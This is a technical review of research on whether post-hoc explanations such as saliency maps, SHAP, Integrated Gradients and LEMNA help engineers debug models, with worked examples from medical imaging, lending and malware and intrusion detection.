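People also hope to learn from a model what causes what, but a model trained on past records learns associations. The asthma rule was a true association, and even a perfectly faithful explanation of it would mislead a reader who took it for a cause. Fairness is another reason to want explanations. Someone whom a model turns down for a loan or labels as likely to reoffend may want to contest the decision, and European law had just raised the prospect of a right to an explanation. To contest a decision, people need reasons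 they can object to, and a list of influential features doesn't provide enough.

Lipton also discussed whether a model would keep working when conditions change, including when people change their behaviour because of the model. His example was the American credit score, which depends partly on how much of their available credit people use. A borrower can raise the score by asking for a higher limit and spending the same amount, without changing the risk of default. Explaining the score to borrowers is fair to them, but they also learn how to raise it this way.

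He was also sceptical of the usual remedies, including linear models with thousands of features. He warned that developers who choose post-hoc explanations because people find them plausible may end up with wrong ones.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argued that the need for explanation comes from incompleteness, meaning that people have not put everything they want into the objective the model optimises. They distinguished incompleteness from uncertainty, which one can measure and report as a number. Software that sorts letters by postal code needs no explanation, because the task is well understood and mistakes do little harm. Safety is harder to specify fully, because nobody can list every situation in which, for instance, a self-driving car might fail. Fairness is often too abstract to write into a formula in advance. In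 such cases an explanation lets a person check for what the formula left out.

They also asked for better tests, and described three kinds. The first gives real users their real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and checks whether explanations help them do it better. The second gives ordinary people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from the input and the explanation. The third uses no people and measures a stand-in, such as the depth of a decision tree. It is by far the cheapest, but tree depth is informative only if somebody has already shown that people do better with shallower trees. The husky experiment was of the second kind. It measured whether students could spot a fault in a simplified setting, and left open whether an engineer with a real model, and no idea what was wrong with it, would find the fault.

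## Tests of explanations as debugging tools, from 2018

### Who used the explanations

Bhatt and colleagues interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations to find out who used explanations and what for. About twenty were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams had no explanation tools yet. Most of them struggled to debug their models. They wanted to know why a model did badly on certain inputs and which features they could drop, and one asked how to divide importance among features that affect each other. The other thirty or so came from organisations that had tried explanations, most of which belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit where several of the researchers worked. The sample therefore probably leans towards organisations with an interest in the subject.

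Even in this sample, five of the eight uses of explanations that the researchers list were for machine learning engineers. The other three were for loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. None of the eight was for a borrower, a patient or anyone else whom the model was used to assess.

Some of the reasons were technical. One insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums. Influence functions were too slow, and many of the customers they identified were outliers who came up for every driver. Counterfactual explanations can describe people who could not exist, and some explanations might leak private data. Many organisations had also never decided what they wanted explanations for.

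Another reason was that explanations often conflicted with experts' judgement. Organisations treated the judgement of their own specialists as the standard, and some had a specialist check each explanation before a user saw it. One company that served lenders preferred Shapley values to LIME partly because LIME's explanations clashed with human intuition. Choosing a debugging tool this way is risky, because an explanation can look wrong either when it is bad or when the model is. Finding out which requires a model already known to be sound or faulty, and researchers had started to build such models in 2018.

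### Scrambling the model

If someone destroys what a model has learned, an explanation of that model should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). For the lender's formula, the gradient is (2, −3), so replacing the weights with random numbers changes the explanation. For a deep network, they replaced the weights with random numbers one layer at a time, from the output down to the input, and compared the saliency map at each stage with the original. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than guessing on new images, so its saliency maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

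Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed however much of the network the researchers scrambled, so an engineer using guided backpropagation could get the same map from a working network and a broken one. The maps have crisp outlines and look convincing, but an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model, produces much the same picture.

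With Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input, the bird was still visible in the map after several layers had been scrambled. With a black baseline, both methods assign zero to every black pixel, whatever the weights are. Suppose two bright pixels on a black background receive 6 and −4, and after scrambling they receive −5 and 3. The signs have flipped, but a heat map of absolute values still highlights the same two pixels. Adebayo and colleagues found that the rank correlation between the maps from before and after scrambling fell to about zero almost immediately if they kept the signs, but stayed much higher if they dropped them. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that the methods that leave the gradient calculation unmodified, including Integrated Gradients, respond to scrambling.

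*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's results depend on the task. In a photograph of one object, a good map and one that merely traces outlines may both highlight the object. The paper instead used pictures that contain two things, such as a digit and a shape, where only one determines the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct one in these pictures and passed the test.

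Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised a more basic objection in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them had developed layer-wise relevance propagation, which scores badly on the scrambling test, so they had a stake in the outcome, but their arguments can be checked. They compared the test with occlusion, which blurs the parts of an image that a map marks as important and measures how far the model's score falls. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation did substantially better on occlusion than the gradient methods that had scored best on the scrambling test.

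One cause of the conflict is noise. A common way to compare two maps is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical maps and near 0 for unrelated ones. For each patch, it multiplies a term for average brightness by

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. With variances of 1 and C = 0.01, identical maps get 1. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of zero and get about 0.005, which counts as an excellent result in the scrambling test. A method that ignored the model and drew random dots would therefore pass. The gradients of deep networks look rather like noise, so some of their success may have come from that.

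The other cause is that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, nothing above them can, and a faithful map will leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Some networks also have connections that carry signals around the randomised layer. In one such network, ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed correlated with the original scores after the researchers randomised a layer, so a faithful explanation should also stay similar.

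Binder and colleagues accept that a good explanation must depend on what the model has learned. They object to using this test to rank methods, and that objection seems decisive. It is a weaker defense of guided backpropagation. The argument about intact lower layers doesn't apply to a network in which every layer has been randomized, and guided backpropagation's maps barely changed there either. The method's good results in occlusion tests may only mean that an outline of the main object is often a decent guess at what matters.

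Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier, found that scrambling changed the maps a great deal, and took this as a sign that the maps highlight the regions the model uses. That doesn't follow, because maps of random dots would have changed just as much. The test can only rule out bad methods.

### Planting faults

Debugging involves more than distinguishing a trained network from a scrambled one. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted four kinds of fault in image classifiers and tested up to fifteen attribution methods on them.

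The methods did best when the bug was a spurious correlation. The researchers pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting classifier scored 97% on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds, and the maps put weight on them. Most methods had an SSIM between 0.44 and 0.70 against a reference map that put all the weight on the background, and two were below 0.1. All fifteen scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against a looser reference, built partly from each method's own map of the bare background.

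The other faults were harder to see. When the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels, the map for a mislabelled picture looked nearly the same as the map from a model that had learned the right label (SSIM 0.73 to 0.99). Influence functions seem better suited to this fault. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) cites an earlier experiment in which Koh and Liang also flipped 10% of the labels and showed that influence functions help people find the flipped ones. When a bug reset the upper layers of a network, the maps from guided backpropagation and related methods also barely changed.

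The last fault was an input of a kind the model had never seen. The researchers gave pictures of clothes to a network trained on handwritten digits. Its gradient maps looked much like those from a network trained on clothes, with an SSIM of 0.70, although the two networks' pixel rankings were almost uncorrelated (about 0.001). A person looking at the maps would have had little reason to suspect the fault.

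They then asked 54 people to play quality tester at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The medians were:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
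| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The testers firmly rejected the model with wrong labels, but mostly because they could see that it named the wrong breed. For the model that relied on backgrounds, a majority remarked that the map did not highlight the part they expected, yet some still recommended the model. Adebayo and colleagues point out that dog breeds may have made the predictions too easy to check. With X-rays, a tester without medical training would have had to rely more on the maps.

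Anyone who looks at the training pictures can guess that a model might rely on the sky behind every bird, or on the snow behind the wolves in the husky experiment. An engineer with a real model usually doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied that situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. For example, they put a hospital's tag on every hand X-ray of a child before puberty and trained a model to predict the age group. They counted a model as faulty if adding the tag to other images switched more than 85% of them to the tagged class, and as clean if it switched fewer than 10%. They also planted a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

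The researchers judged the similarity scores for the tag in the hand X-rays by a rule of thumb: 0.2 to 0.4 is a weak likeness, 0.5 to 0.7 a moderate one and anything above 0.75 a strong one.

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model, tagged image: likeness to a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean model, tagged image: likeness to a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
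| Untagged image: likeness of the faulty and clean models' maps | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

An engineer who already suspects the tag can pick a tagged image and see the tag highlighted, but this is weak evidence that the model uses it. Explanations highlight the tag almost as strongly in a model that ignores it. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps even highlighted the tag slightly more in the clean model (0.76) than in the faulty one (0.71).

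The last row covers the engineer who suspects nothing and looks only at untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert her. Their numbers support this less clearly, because for three of the methods the likeness between the two models' maps was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by their own rule. She could not see that difference, though, because she has no clean model to compare hers with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a measure for this situation that works across all types of explanation, and concluded more mildly that some post-hoc explanations may be effective. Neither result helps much with the blurred background, which the attribution methods could not reliably reveal even to someone who knew about it.

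The 2022 paper also included a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. The researchers told some participants about possible spurious signals and left the others uninformed. Besides SmoothGrad and influence functions, they tried TCAV, a method in which the user supplies examples of a concept, such as stripes, and measures how strongly a class score responds to it. The control group saw only predictions. The median ratings, on the same scale of 1 to 5, were:

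| Method | Clean model, uninformed | Clean model, informed | Faulty model, uninformed | Faulty model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Uninformed people who saw explanations gave the faulty model a 3, lower than the control group's 4. But a 3 is neutral, and people who saw influence functions also gave the clean model a 3. Only informed people who saw TCAV explanations rated the faulty model negatively, and TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of. The researchers therefore advise anyone who suspects a visible signal to find inputs that contain it and compute the explanation for the class it would favour.

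Professional experience may help less than one would hope. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues, 2026) cites 2020 research by Kaur and colleagues, which found that data scientists often over-trust and misuse these tools.

### What an attribution cannot guarantee

None of these experiments rules out better results from better methods or better-trained users. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that one popular family of methods has a limit that neither improvement can remove.

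The family consists of methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get for its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

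A positive attribution for income does not mean that earning more would raise the loan applicant's score, although that is a natural conclusion. Her income is 3, the reference applicant's is 1, and both methods give her income +4. The first lender's formula adds 2 × income to the score, which is 2 for the reference applicant and 6 for her, so earning more would raise her score. A second lender has the same rule for debt, but its income term climbs steadily from 2 at an income of 1 to 7 at an income of 2.5, then falls by 2 for each further unit, reaching 6 at an income of 3. The difference is again 6 − 2 = 4, so every complete and linear method must also give her income +4, and her total score is still 1. But if her income rises to 3.5, her score goes up to 2 with the first lender and down to 0 with the second.

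The reverse also happens. A third lender could treat every income above 2.5 as the first lender does, and count all lower incomes as 2.5. The advice for this applicant would be the same as with the first lender, but her income would now get 6 − 5 = +1.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result as a hypothesis test. A user looks at the attributions and decides whether to accept the claim that raising a feature raises the output. Specificity is her lowest chance of accepting the claim across all the models for which it is true. Sensitivity is her lowest chance of rejecting it across all the models for which it is false. The theorem says that, with any complete and linear method,

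$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

The theorem puts the user at the level of guessing, because the two lenders produce identical attributions and she has to treat them alike. If she rejects the claim with probability τ, she is right about the first lender with probability 1 − τ and about the second with probability τ, and these add up to 1. A coin toss gives ½ for each, and always accepting the claim gives 1 and 0. The hard part of the proof is showing that such a pair exists for any two kinds of behaviour one might want to tell apart.

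The proof assumes that part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user cares about, as the reference income of 1 does here. It also assumes that the model belongs to a class rich enough to include functions that bend outside that range. Neural networks of ordinary size meet this second condition, but purely linear models do not, and most attribution methods give the right answer for them.

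The same reasoning applies to spurious correlations, since an attribution of zero doesn't mean that the model ignores the feature. People do draw that conclusion, and Bilodeau and colleagues quote an example from a study of clinical trials, which took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's estimate of patient survival.

This is a worst-case result, and real models may behave better, so the researchers also looked at less extreme cases. For a very simple family of curves with a randomly chosen coefficient, they proved that the sign of the attribution is wrong between a quarter and a half of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the attributions predicted how the output would respond. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed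 about as well as guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but no method beat guessing on images.

The image result is probably less damaging than it sounds, because each feature was a single pixel and few engineers want to know what happens if one pixel gets slightly brighter. The result doesn't show whether a heat map can locate a hospital tag made of hundreds of pixels. The theorem also doesn't rule out other uses of attributions. The +4 still correctly measures how much of the difference from the reference applicant is due to income. And for very small changes, the plain gradient reliably shows whether the output responds, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients are not guaranteed to.

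For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the much simpler method of running the model many times with different values of the feature. A handful of queries, with incomes from 2.5 to 3.5, can answer the applicant's question. This works well once somebody has a question, but it doesn't help an engineer who has no idea which of a thousand features to vary, as was the case in the 2022 experiments.

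A newer preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), concerns the data scientist's question about features that affect each other. Suppose income and debt are so closely correlated that a lender can train two equally accurate models, one relying mostly on income and the other mostly on debt. When the lender retrains and gets the other model, a ranking of the features must either change or be wrong about one of the models. The preprint argues that under strong correlation no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable across retraining and still put every pair of features in order. The core proof is four lines long, and a computer has checked it. In practice, a finding that debt matters most may no longer hold after the model is retrained.

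### Questioning a model or justifying it

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, think that much of the disappointment comes from confusing two purposes of explanation. Explanations for customers, patients and others affected by a model's decisions have to be simple. Explanations for the people who build and audit models must be faithful, even if they are hard to read. Biecek and Samek call the first kind of work BLUE XAI, after responsible models, legal issues, trust and ethics, and the second RED XAI, for research, explore and debug. The colours come from computer security, where a red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses and a blue team defends it. They think researchers have neglected RED XAI, and that explanations should serve above all to question models.

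They therefore object to reviewers who demand a user study for every new method. A method is good if it measurably benefits its intended users, so if only developers will see an explanation, it doesn't matter whether lay people like it. They also reject scoring explanations against an expert's drawing of where the tumour is, because a mismatch may be caused by a fault in the model, which a developer would want to discover. The company that found LIME's explanations counter-intuitive might have discovered such a fault by investigating them.

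Biecek and Samek also answer Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. They think her criticism applies to explanations that make a doubtful model look respectable. Questioning is useful for readable models too, since ten parameters are already enough to make a model hard to analyse. The pneumonia model supports their view, because it was readable and somebody still had to go through its graphs to notice the asthma pattern.

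This weakens the user studies' evidence against explanations as debugging tools, since many participants had never trained a model, but it does not weaken the results that involve no users. A developer needs faithfulness more than a customer does, so a map that ignores the network's weights, or a score that fits two opposite behaviours, is a bigger problem for the red side than for the blue. Biecek and Samek argue that no single method is enough and that developers should combine several. That is sensible, but a combination helps only if its methods fail in different ways, and Shapley values and Integrated Gradients would give the second lender's applicant the same +4.

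Explanations have helped engineers find faults in practice. One company in Bhatt and colleagues' interviews built software that reads drivers' facial expressions from video. Its engineers trained a detector for raised cheeks and saw from heat maps that it was looking at the mouth, because people who raise their cheeks are usually smiling. As with the source tag on the horse pictures, it helped that the engineers knew where the model ought to look. To limit such problems, the company uses separate networks for signs such as yawning and closed eyes, and feeds their results into a simple model that people can read. But while the engineers could study the heat maps of one video, they could not do so for 100 million frames, and averaging the maps produced nothing meaningful.

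At two other organisations, both of which moderate what users post, debugging had already turned into security testing. One searched for the smallest change that would get a forbidden image past its detector, and used the average size of that change to compare models. The other ranked the words of a post by their gradients and altered the most important ones until the classifier's output changed. Their quality teams were attacking their own models to find weaknesses before an attacker did, which is close to what Biecek and Samek mean by "red".

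The field still lacks a good count of successes. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* suggests a suitable measure, which is how much the model improves after people act on the explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues had already measured this in their word-deletion experiment. Biecek and Samek add that companies may keep their best debugging tools secret, so published research could understate how well such tools work. This may be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

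The distinction between red and blue has caught on to some extent. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025), an AI governance proposal, assigns the red kind to developers and auditors and the blue kind to the public. Engineers may give both less priority. Kareem and colleagues interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product managers at nine news organisations, including the BBC and *Der Spiegel*. Seven of the nine personalise what readers see, but even there explainability was rarely a priority because daily operations came first. Some teams had, however, built visual tools that helped engineers and newsrooms understand each other. The sample is small and from one industry, and a poor news recommendation does less harm than a missed case of pneumonia. But Bhatt and colleagues had chosen most of their interviewees because their organisations already used explanations, and Kareem and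 colleagues did not select theirs that way.

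## Explanations for malware and intrusion detection, from 2018

Like other models, malware and intrusion detectors need debugging because a high test score can rest on a spurious correlation. By 2018 researchers were training deep networks for these tasks and reporting accuracies above 98%, but they had few ways to check what the networks had learned. Most explanation methods came from work on photographs, where small errors do little harm. People can still see that a heat map marks an orange if it is slightly off around the edge, but a heat map that marks the wrong byte in a program may lead an analyst to study the wrong instruction.

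### LEMNA

Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) described *LEMNA*, which they believed to be the first explanation method made for security. Their main test case was finding where functions, the routines that make up a program, start in compiled code. Analysts need to find these starts to take malware apart, but compiled code is a long string of bytes with no marks between functions. They trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence in order and take neighbouring elements into account, to find function starts in 2,200 programs. They also trained a simpler network to detect malicious PDF files from 135 features, such as the number of JavaScript markers in the file.

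People in security often use networks that somebody else has trained, so a black-box explanation method, which needs only a network's inputs and outputs, is useful to them. LIME is one such method, but it treats features as independent, while a recurrent network responds to combinations of them. For example, the bytes 55 89 e5 together are a standard function opening, though none of them means much alone.

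LIME also assumes that a single linear formula describes the model well near the input. Suppose a detector scores files by how far their size is from normal. Files that are 2 units too small, 1 too small, 1 too large and 2 too large then score 2, 1, 1 and 2. If all four count equally, the best single line through these points is flat, so size would appear to have no influence. Two lines fit perfectly, a falling one for the files that are too small and a rising one for those that are too large. The rising line correctly explains the score of a file that is 2 units too large.

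LEMNA therefore fits several linear formulas at once:

1. Make 500 altered copies of the input by switching off random features, and record the model's output for each.
2. Start with a guess at six linear formulas, and assign each copy to the formula that predicts its output best.
3. Refit each formula to the copies assigned to it, while keeping the weights of neighbouring features similar.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the formulas settle.
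5. Pick the formula that best matches the model near the original input, and report the features with the largest weights.

The combination of formulas is a mixture regression, and the restriction in step 3 is the fused lasso:

$$y = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(\beta_k x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \sum_{j=2}^{M} |\beta_{kj} - \beta_{k(j-1)}| \le S$$

K is the number of formulas, π their shares in the mixture, β their weights, ε random error and M the number of features. The second expression limits the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring weights to at most S. For example, the middle three of five bytes might form a function opening. The differences add up to 3.6 for the weights 0, 0.9, 0, 0.9, 0 and to 1.2 for the weights 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0. If S is 2, only the second set is possible, and its three equal weights mark the opening as a block.

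Guo and colleagues set S to 0.0001 for code. Taken literally, this keeps all 200 weights of a formula within 0.0001 of one another, so the bytes are ranked by very small differences. For PDFs, whose features depend less on their neighbours, they set S to 10,000, which effectively removes the restriction.

LEMNA approximated the networks much more closely than LIME did. On function starts, where the network's output lies between 0 and 1, LIME's typical error was 0.15 to 0.18 and LEMNA's was 0.01 to 0.02. On PDFs, LIME's was 0.12 and LEMNA's was 0.03. Part of this advantage may come from LEMNA's flexibility, since its six formulas have 135 weights each, or 810 in total, to fit to 500 copies of a PDF.

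A second test is more convincing because it checks the chosen features against the network itself. When Guo and colleagues switched off the five bytes that LEMNA ranked highest out of 200, the network's output stayed the same in at most 25% of cases. On the PDFs, the features LIME chose were about as poor as randomly chosen ones.

The explanations showed that the networks had learned some rules that experts also use. For instance, compilers often fill the space before a function with the byte 90, which tells the processor to do nothing, and one network treated this padding as a sign of a function start. Other explanations showed why the networks made mistakes. The byte c3 normally ends a function, so the next byte is usually the start of another. In one program, the compiler had put c3 in the middle of a function, and the network wrongly reported that a new function started after it.

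To fix such errors, Guo and colleagues made between 2 and 15 copies of each misclassified input, replacing the five most misleading features with random values. They then added the copies to the training data and retrained the network. O0 to O3 are the compiler's optimisation levels, from none (O0) to heavy (O3).

| Detector | Missed, before | Missed, after | False alarms, before | False alarms, after |
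|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function starts, O0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Function starts, O1 | 48 | 23 | 33 | 29 |
| Function starts, O2 | 107 | 59 | 129 | 62 |
| Function starts, O3 | 83 | 15 | 41 | 39 |
| Malicious PDFs | 28 | 10 | 13 | 5 |

These counts come from test sets of 4 to 5 million bytes and 3,000 PDFs, so the networks were already very accurate. The errors used to create the new training samples seem to come from the same test sets. If so, the table shows that the repair worked on known errors, and the benefit for new programs could be smaller.

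### Six criteria

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) compared LEMNA with five other explanation methods on four detectors in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*. Two of these detect Android malware, one from Drebin's features and the other from an app's raw instructions. The third detects malicious PDFs and the fourth finds vulnerable code in C and C++. All are small networks of four to six layers. The choice of method mattered a lot. For the vulnerable-code detector, each method picked a different set of ten top features.

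Warnecke and colleagues therefore proposed six criteria:

- **Descriptive accuracy.** Remove the k most relevant features and see how far the model's score for its original answer falls. The faster it falls as k grows, the better the explanation.
- **Sparsity.** Most features should get a relevance near zero, because an analyst can look at only a few.
- **Completeness.** The method should return a usable explanation for every input. (This is a different property from the completeness of Integrated Gradients.)
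- **Stability.** Running the method twice on the same input should give the same top features.
- **Efficiency.** The method should not hold up the analyst's work.
- **Robustness.** An attacker should not be able to change the explanation independently of the decision.

The first two apply in any field. The other four matter more in security, because an attacker can choose inputs that make an explanation fail. The averages over the four detectors were:

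| Method | Accuracy (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Complete | Stability (1 is best) | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | yes | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.454 | 0.873 | yes | 1.000 | 0.05 |
| Gradient | 0.600 | 0.867 | yes | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | no | 0.353 | 0.2 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | no | 0.289 | 180 |
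| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | no | 0.279 | 4.8 |

Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation did best overall. Warnecke and colleagues rated no method as robust, but they based this on published attacks and did not test robustness themselves.

The three black-box methods failed on completeness because they learn from altered copies of the input, and to explain a decision they need some copies on which it changes. The problem is specific to malware, where only a few features make an app look malicious and a great many make it look harmless. Switching features off can therefore change the decision from malicious to harmless, but hardly ever the reverse. For 69% of the harmless apps in the Drebin data, fewer than one copy in twenty was classified as malicious. The method may then return a list of zeros, and an analyst investigating an infection would not learn why the detector let the app through.

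Stability, measured as the average overlap between the top features from different runs, was also poor. For the detector that reads raw instructions, LIME's overlap was 4% and SHAP's was below 1%. Apps in this dataset can have more than 500,000 instructions, and 500 random copies are far too few to cover them. LEMNA needed about an hour for the largest app.

LEMNA's low rank conflicts with the results of Guo and colleagues, who had found it far better than LIME. Both groups used the same kind of PDF detector and 500 altered copies, but Warnecke and colleagues wrote their own version of LEMNA, with three linear formulas instead of six. This probably doesn't explain the gap, because Guo and colleagues had found little difference between four and six. LEMNA also did worse than LIME on vulnerable code (0.764 against 0.571, where lower is better), although it was designed for recurrent networks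 like the detector used there. The fused lasso may be part of the reason, because it spreads relevance over neighbouring features. For one malicious app, relevance propagation marked 14 instructions as clearly relevant and LEMNA marked 2,048.

The methods that did best need access to the inside of a model, so an auditor without that access cannot use them. Warnecke and colleagues suggest that the auditor instead use model extraction, usually an attacker's technique, to copy the model by querying it, and then explain the copy. About 70% of the top ten features for the copy matched those for the original on one detector, and about 55% on another. These explanations were closer to the original's than those from black-box methods, but they got three to five of the top ten features wrong, so they are hardly reliable evidence about the original model.

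### Shortcuts in the training data

As a by-product of the comparison, Warnecke and colleagues found that some features unrelated to security strongly influenced the decisions in each of the four detection tasks. This may have been their most useful result. The PDF detector used the number of boxes in US letter size. The Android detector treated a touchscreen, a launcher icon and internet access as signs of a harmless app, though malicious apps often have them too. The detector for vulnerable code gave weight to semicolons and brackets, and it cut every snippet to 50 tokens, which sometimes removed the lines an expert would need.

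Other explanations were reassuring. In one family of Android malware, the highlighted instructions came from the routine that intercepts text messages and calls, stores them and sends them to an outside server.

*SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022), a review of explainable machine learning in security, works through a similar case as a tutorial. In it, a designer has trained a detector for botnet traffic, which comes from computers that an attacker controls remotely. The dataset, CTU-13, has records of about 65 million harmless connections and 1.5 million connections from virtual machines infected with real malware. The detector combines many small decision trees and reached a balanced accuracy of 86.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on malicious connections and the accuracy on harmless ones, so guessing gives 50%. A single tree with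 nine nodes, small enough to read, reached 83.6%.

SHAP showed that the detector relied heavily on the destination port, the source port and the start time. The readable tree also used the start time and source port. The start time is useless for detecting future attacks, because new connections will all have later start times than the training data. Nadeem and colleagues confirmed the problem by moving the start time of one harmless connection four weeks earlier. The detector had originally given this connection a 65% probability of being malicious, but after the change it gave a 94% probability of being harmless.

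The source port is no better, since the operating system usually assigns it arbitrarily. The infected machines in the laboratory happened to use a small range of ports, which made them identifiable. Nadeem and colleagues note that several recent detectors use the same features.

Retraining without the start time and source port reduced the detector's balanced accuracy to 74.4% and the readable tree's to 58.1%. Nadeem and colleagues call this an improvement because these shortcuts had inflated the earlier scores. That is reasonable, but they did not test either version on another network, so the detector's accuracy there is unknown. The results also weaken their advice to prefer readable models, because the readable tree's gap behind the detector grew from 2.8 points to 16.3 once neither model could use the shortcuts.

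The tutorial also shows how explanations can mislead. For one attack the detector missed, SHAP gave most of the weight to destination port 3389, which remote desktop software uses. Attackers often target that port, so an analyst would expect it to count as a warning, but it had pushed the detector towards "harmless" because the machines that used remote desktops in the training data, CTU-13, were mostly harmless. The designer could not have learned this from the SHAP values alone.

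For one false alarm, SHAP ranked the state of the connection first, with a value of 0.23, while LIME gave it 0.01 and put the source port first. Across 140 connections, the two methods disagreed on the top three features 25.5% of the time by the researchers' measure. LIME also gave very low weights to nearly every feature of nearly every connection. Nadeem and colleagues attribute this to LIME's lack of confidence in the neighbourhood of those connections, though an analyst might conclude that similar connections would get the same label. LEMNA gave one feature of the false alarm a weight of 1 and the others almost nothing, and the researchers left LEMNA out of the analysis.

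Deleting a suspicious feature is a crude fix, since the feature may also contain real information. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) presents a platform for collecting network data that lets researchers correct the data instead. The platform's developers trained four different models to tell harmless traffic from malicious traffic on a university network in Santa Barbara. They then used Trustee, a tool that Jacobs and colleagues introduced in 2022, to extract a decision tree from each model as a surrogate model of the whole classifier.

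The top parts of the four trees were identical. All four models relied on the packets' time to live, a counter that every router along the way lowers by one. Almost all the machines that produced harmless traffic had the same value, because the university's network has a flat structure. The LIME and SHAP results were consistent with this finding but, according to the developers, would not have been enough to establish it alone.

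The developers changed the way they collected data and trained the models again. The new trees had another shortcut at the top, the initial window size, which is how much data one side of a connection is at first ready to receive. After another round of collection, they saw no obvious shortcuts. Because four different models had learned the same shortcuts, the fault was clearly in the data. Caruana's team could not have collected new data to fix the same problem with the asthma patients, because hospitals would have had to withhold intensive care from them.

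### Help for analysts

Most of the work that Nadeem and colleagues reviewed was for the people who use detectors. They read more than 300 papers, mainly from 2014 onwards, and chose 75 to classify. Of these, 58% were meant to assist users, for example by ranking alerts, explaining false alarms, highlighting vulnerable lines of code or warning people about phishing sites. Only 22.3% supported designers, either in checking a model or in checking its explanations. (The percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 75, probably because some papers count more than once.)

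Security teams need explanations for the alerts they receive. Sommer and Paxson had described operators who could not act on an alarm they didn't understand, and Nadeem and colleagues report that analysts in security operations centres suffer from "alert fatigue". Some analysts have a contractual duty to review every alert, so they may use a model to set priorities but not to discard alerts.

However, only 14% of the work included a user study, and those studies had a median of 8 participants. Eight people are too few to show much. If six of them did better with explanations, chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in seven. Researchers often avoid user studies because analysts' time is expensive, and report a few successful examples instead. Nadeem and colleagues warn that this invites cherry-picking.

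The studies they describe had mixed results. One dashboard showed an approximate decision path and the most important features, and analysts who used it generally found it helpful. Another tool mostly plotted errors and listed the top anomalies, but analysts could need a full day to get used to it. A third tool let malware analysts explore the paths of about 100 decision trees, but this did not make the model easier to understand.

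In another *SoK*, Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023) interviewed security experts and tested nine explanation methods on three tasks: finding anomalies in system logs, predicting malware and detecting manipulated images. Like Warnecke and colleagues, they found that the methods disagreed and that those working backwards through the network identified relevant features better than those using altered copies of the input. From the interviews, they concluded that existing methods have very poor usability and that explanations need to fit expert knowledge better.

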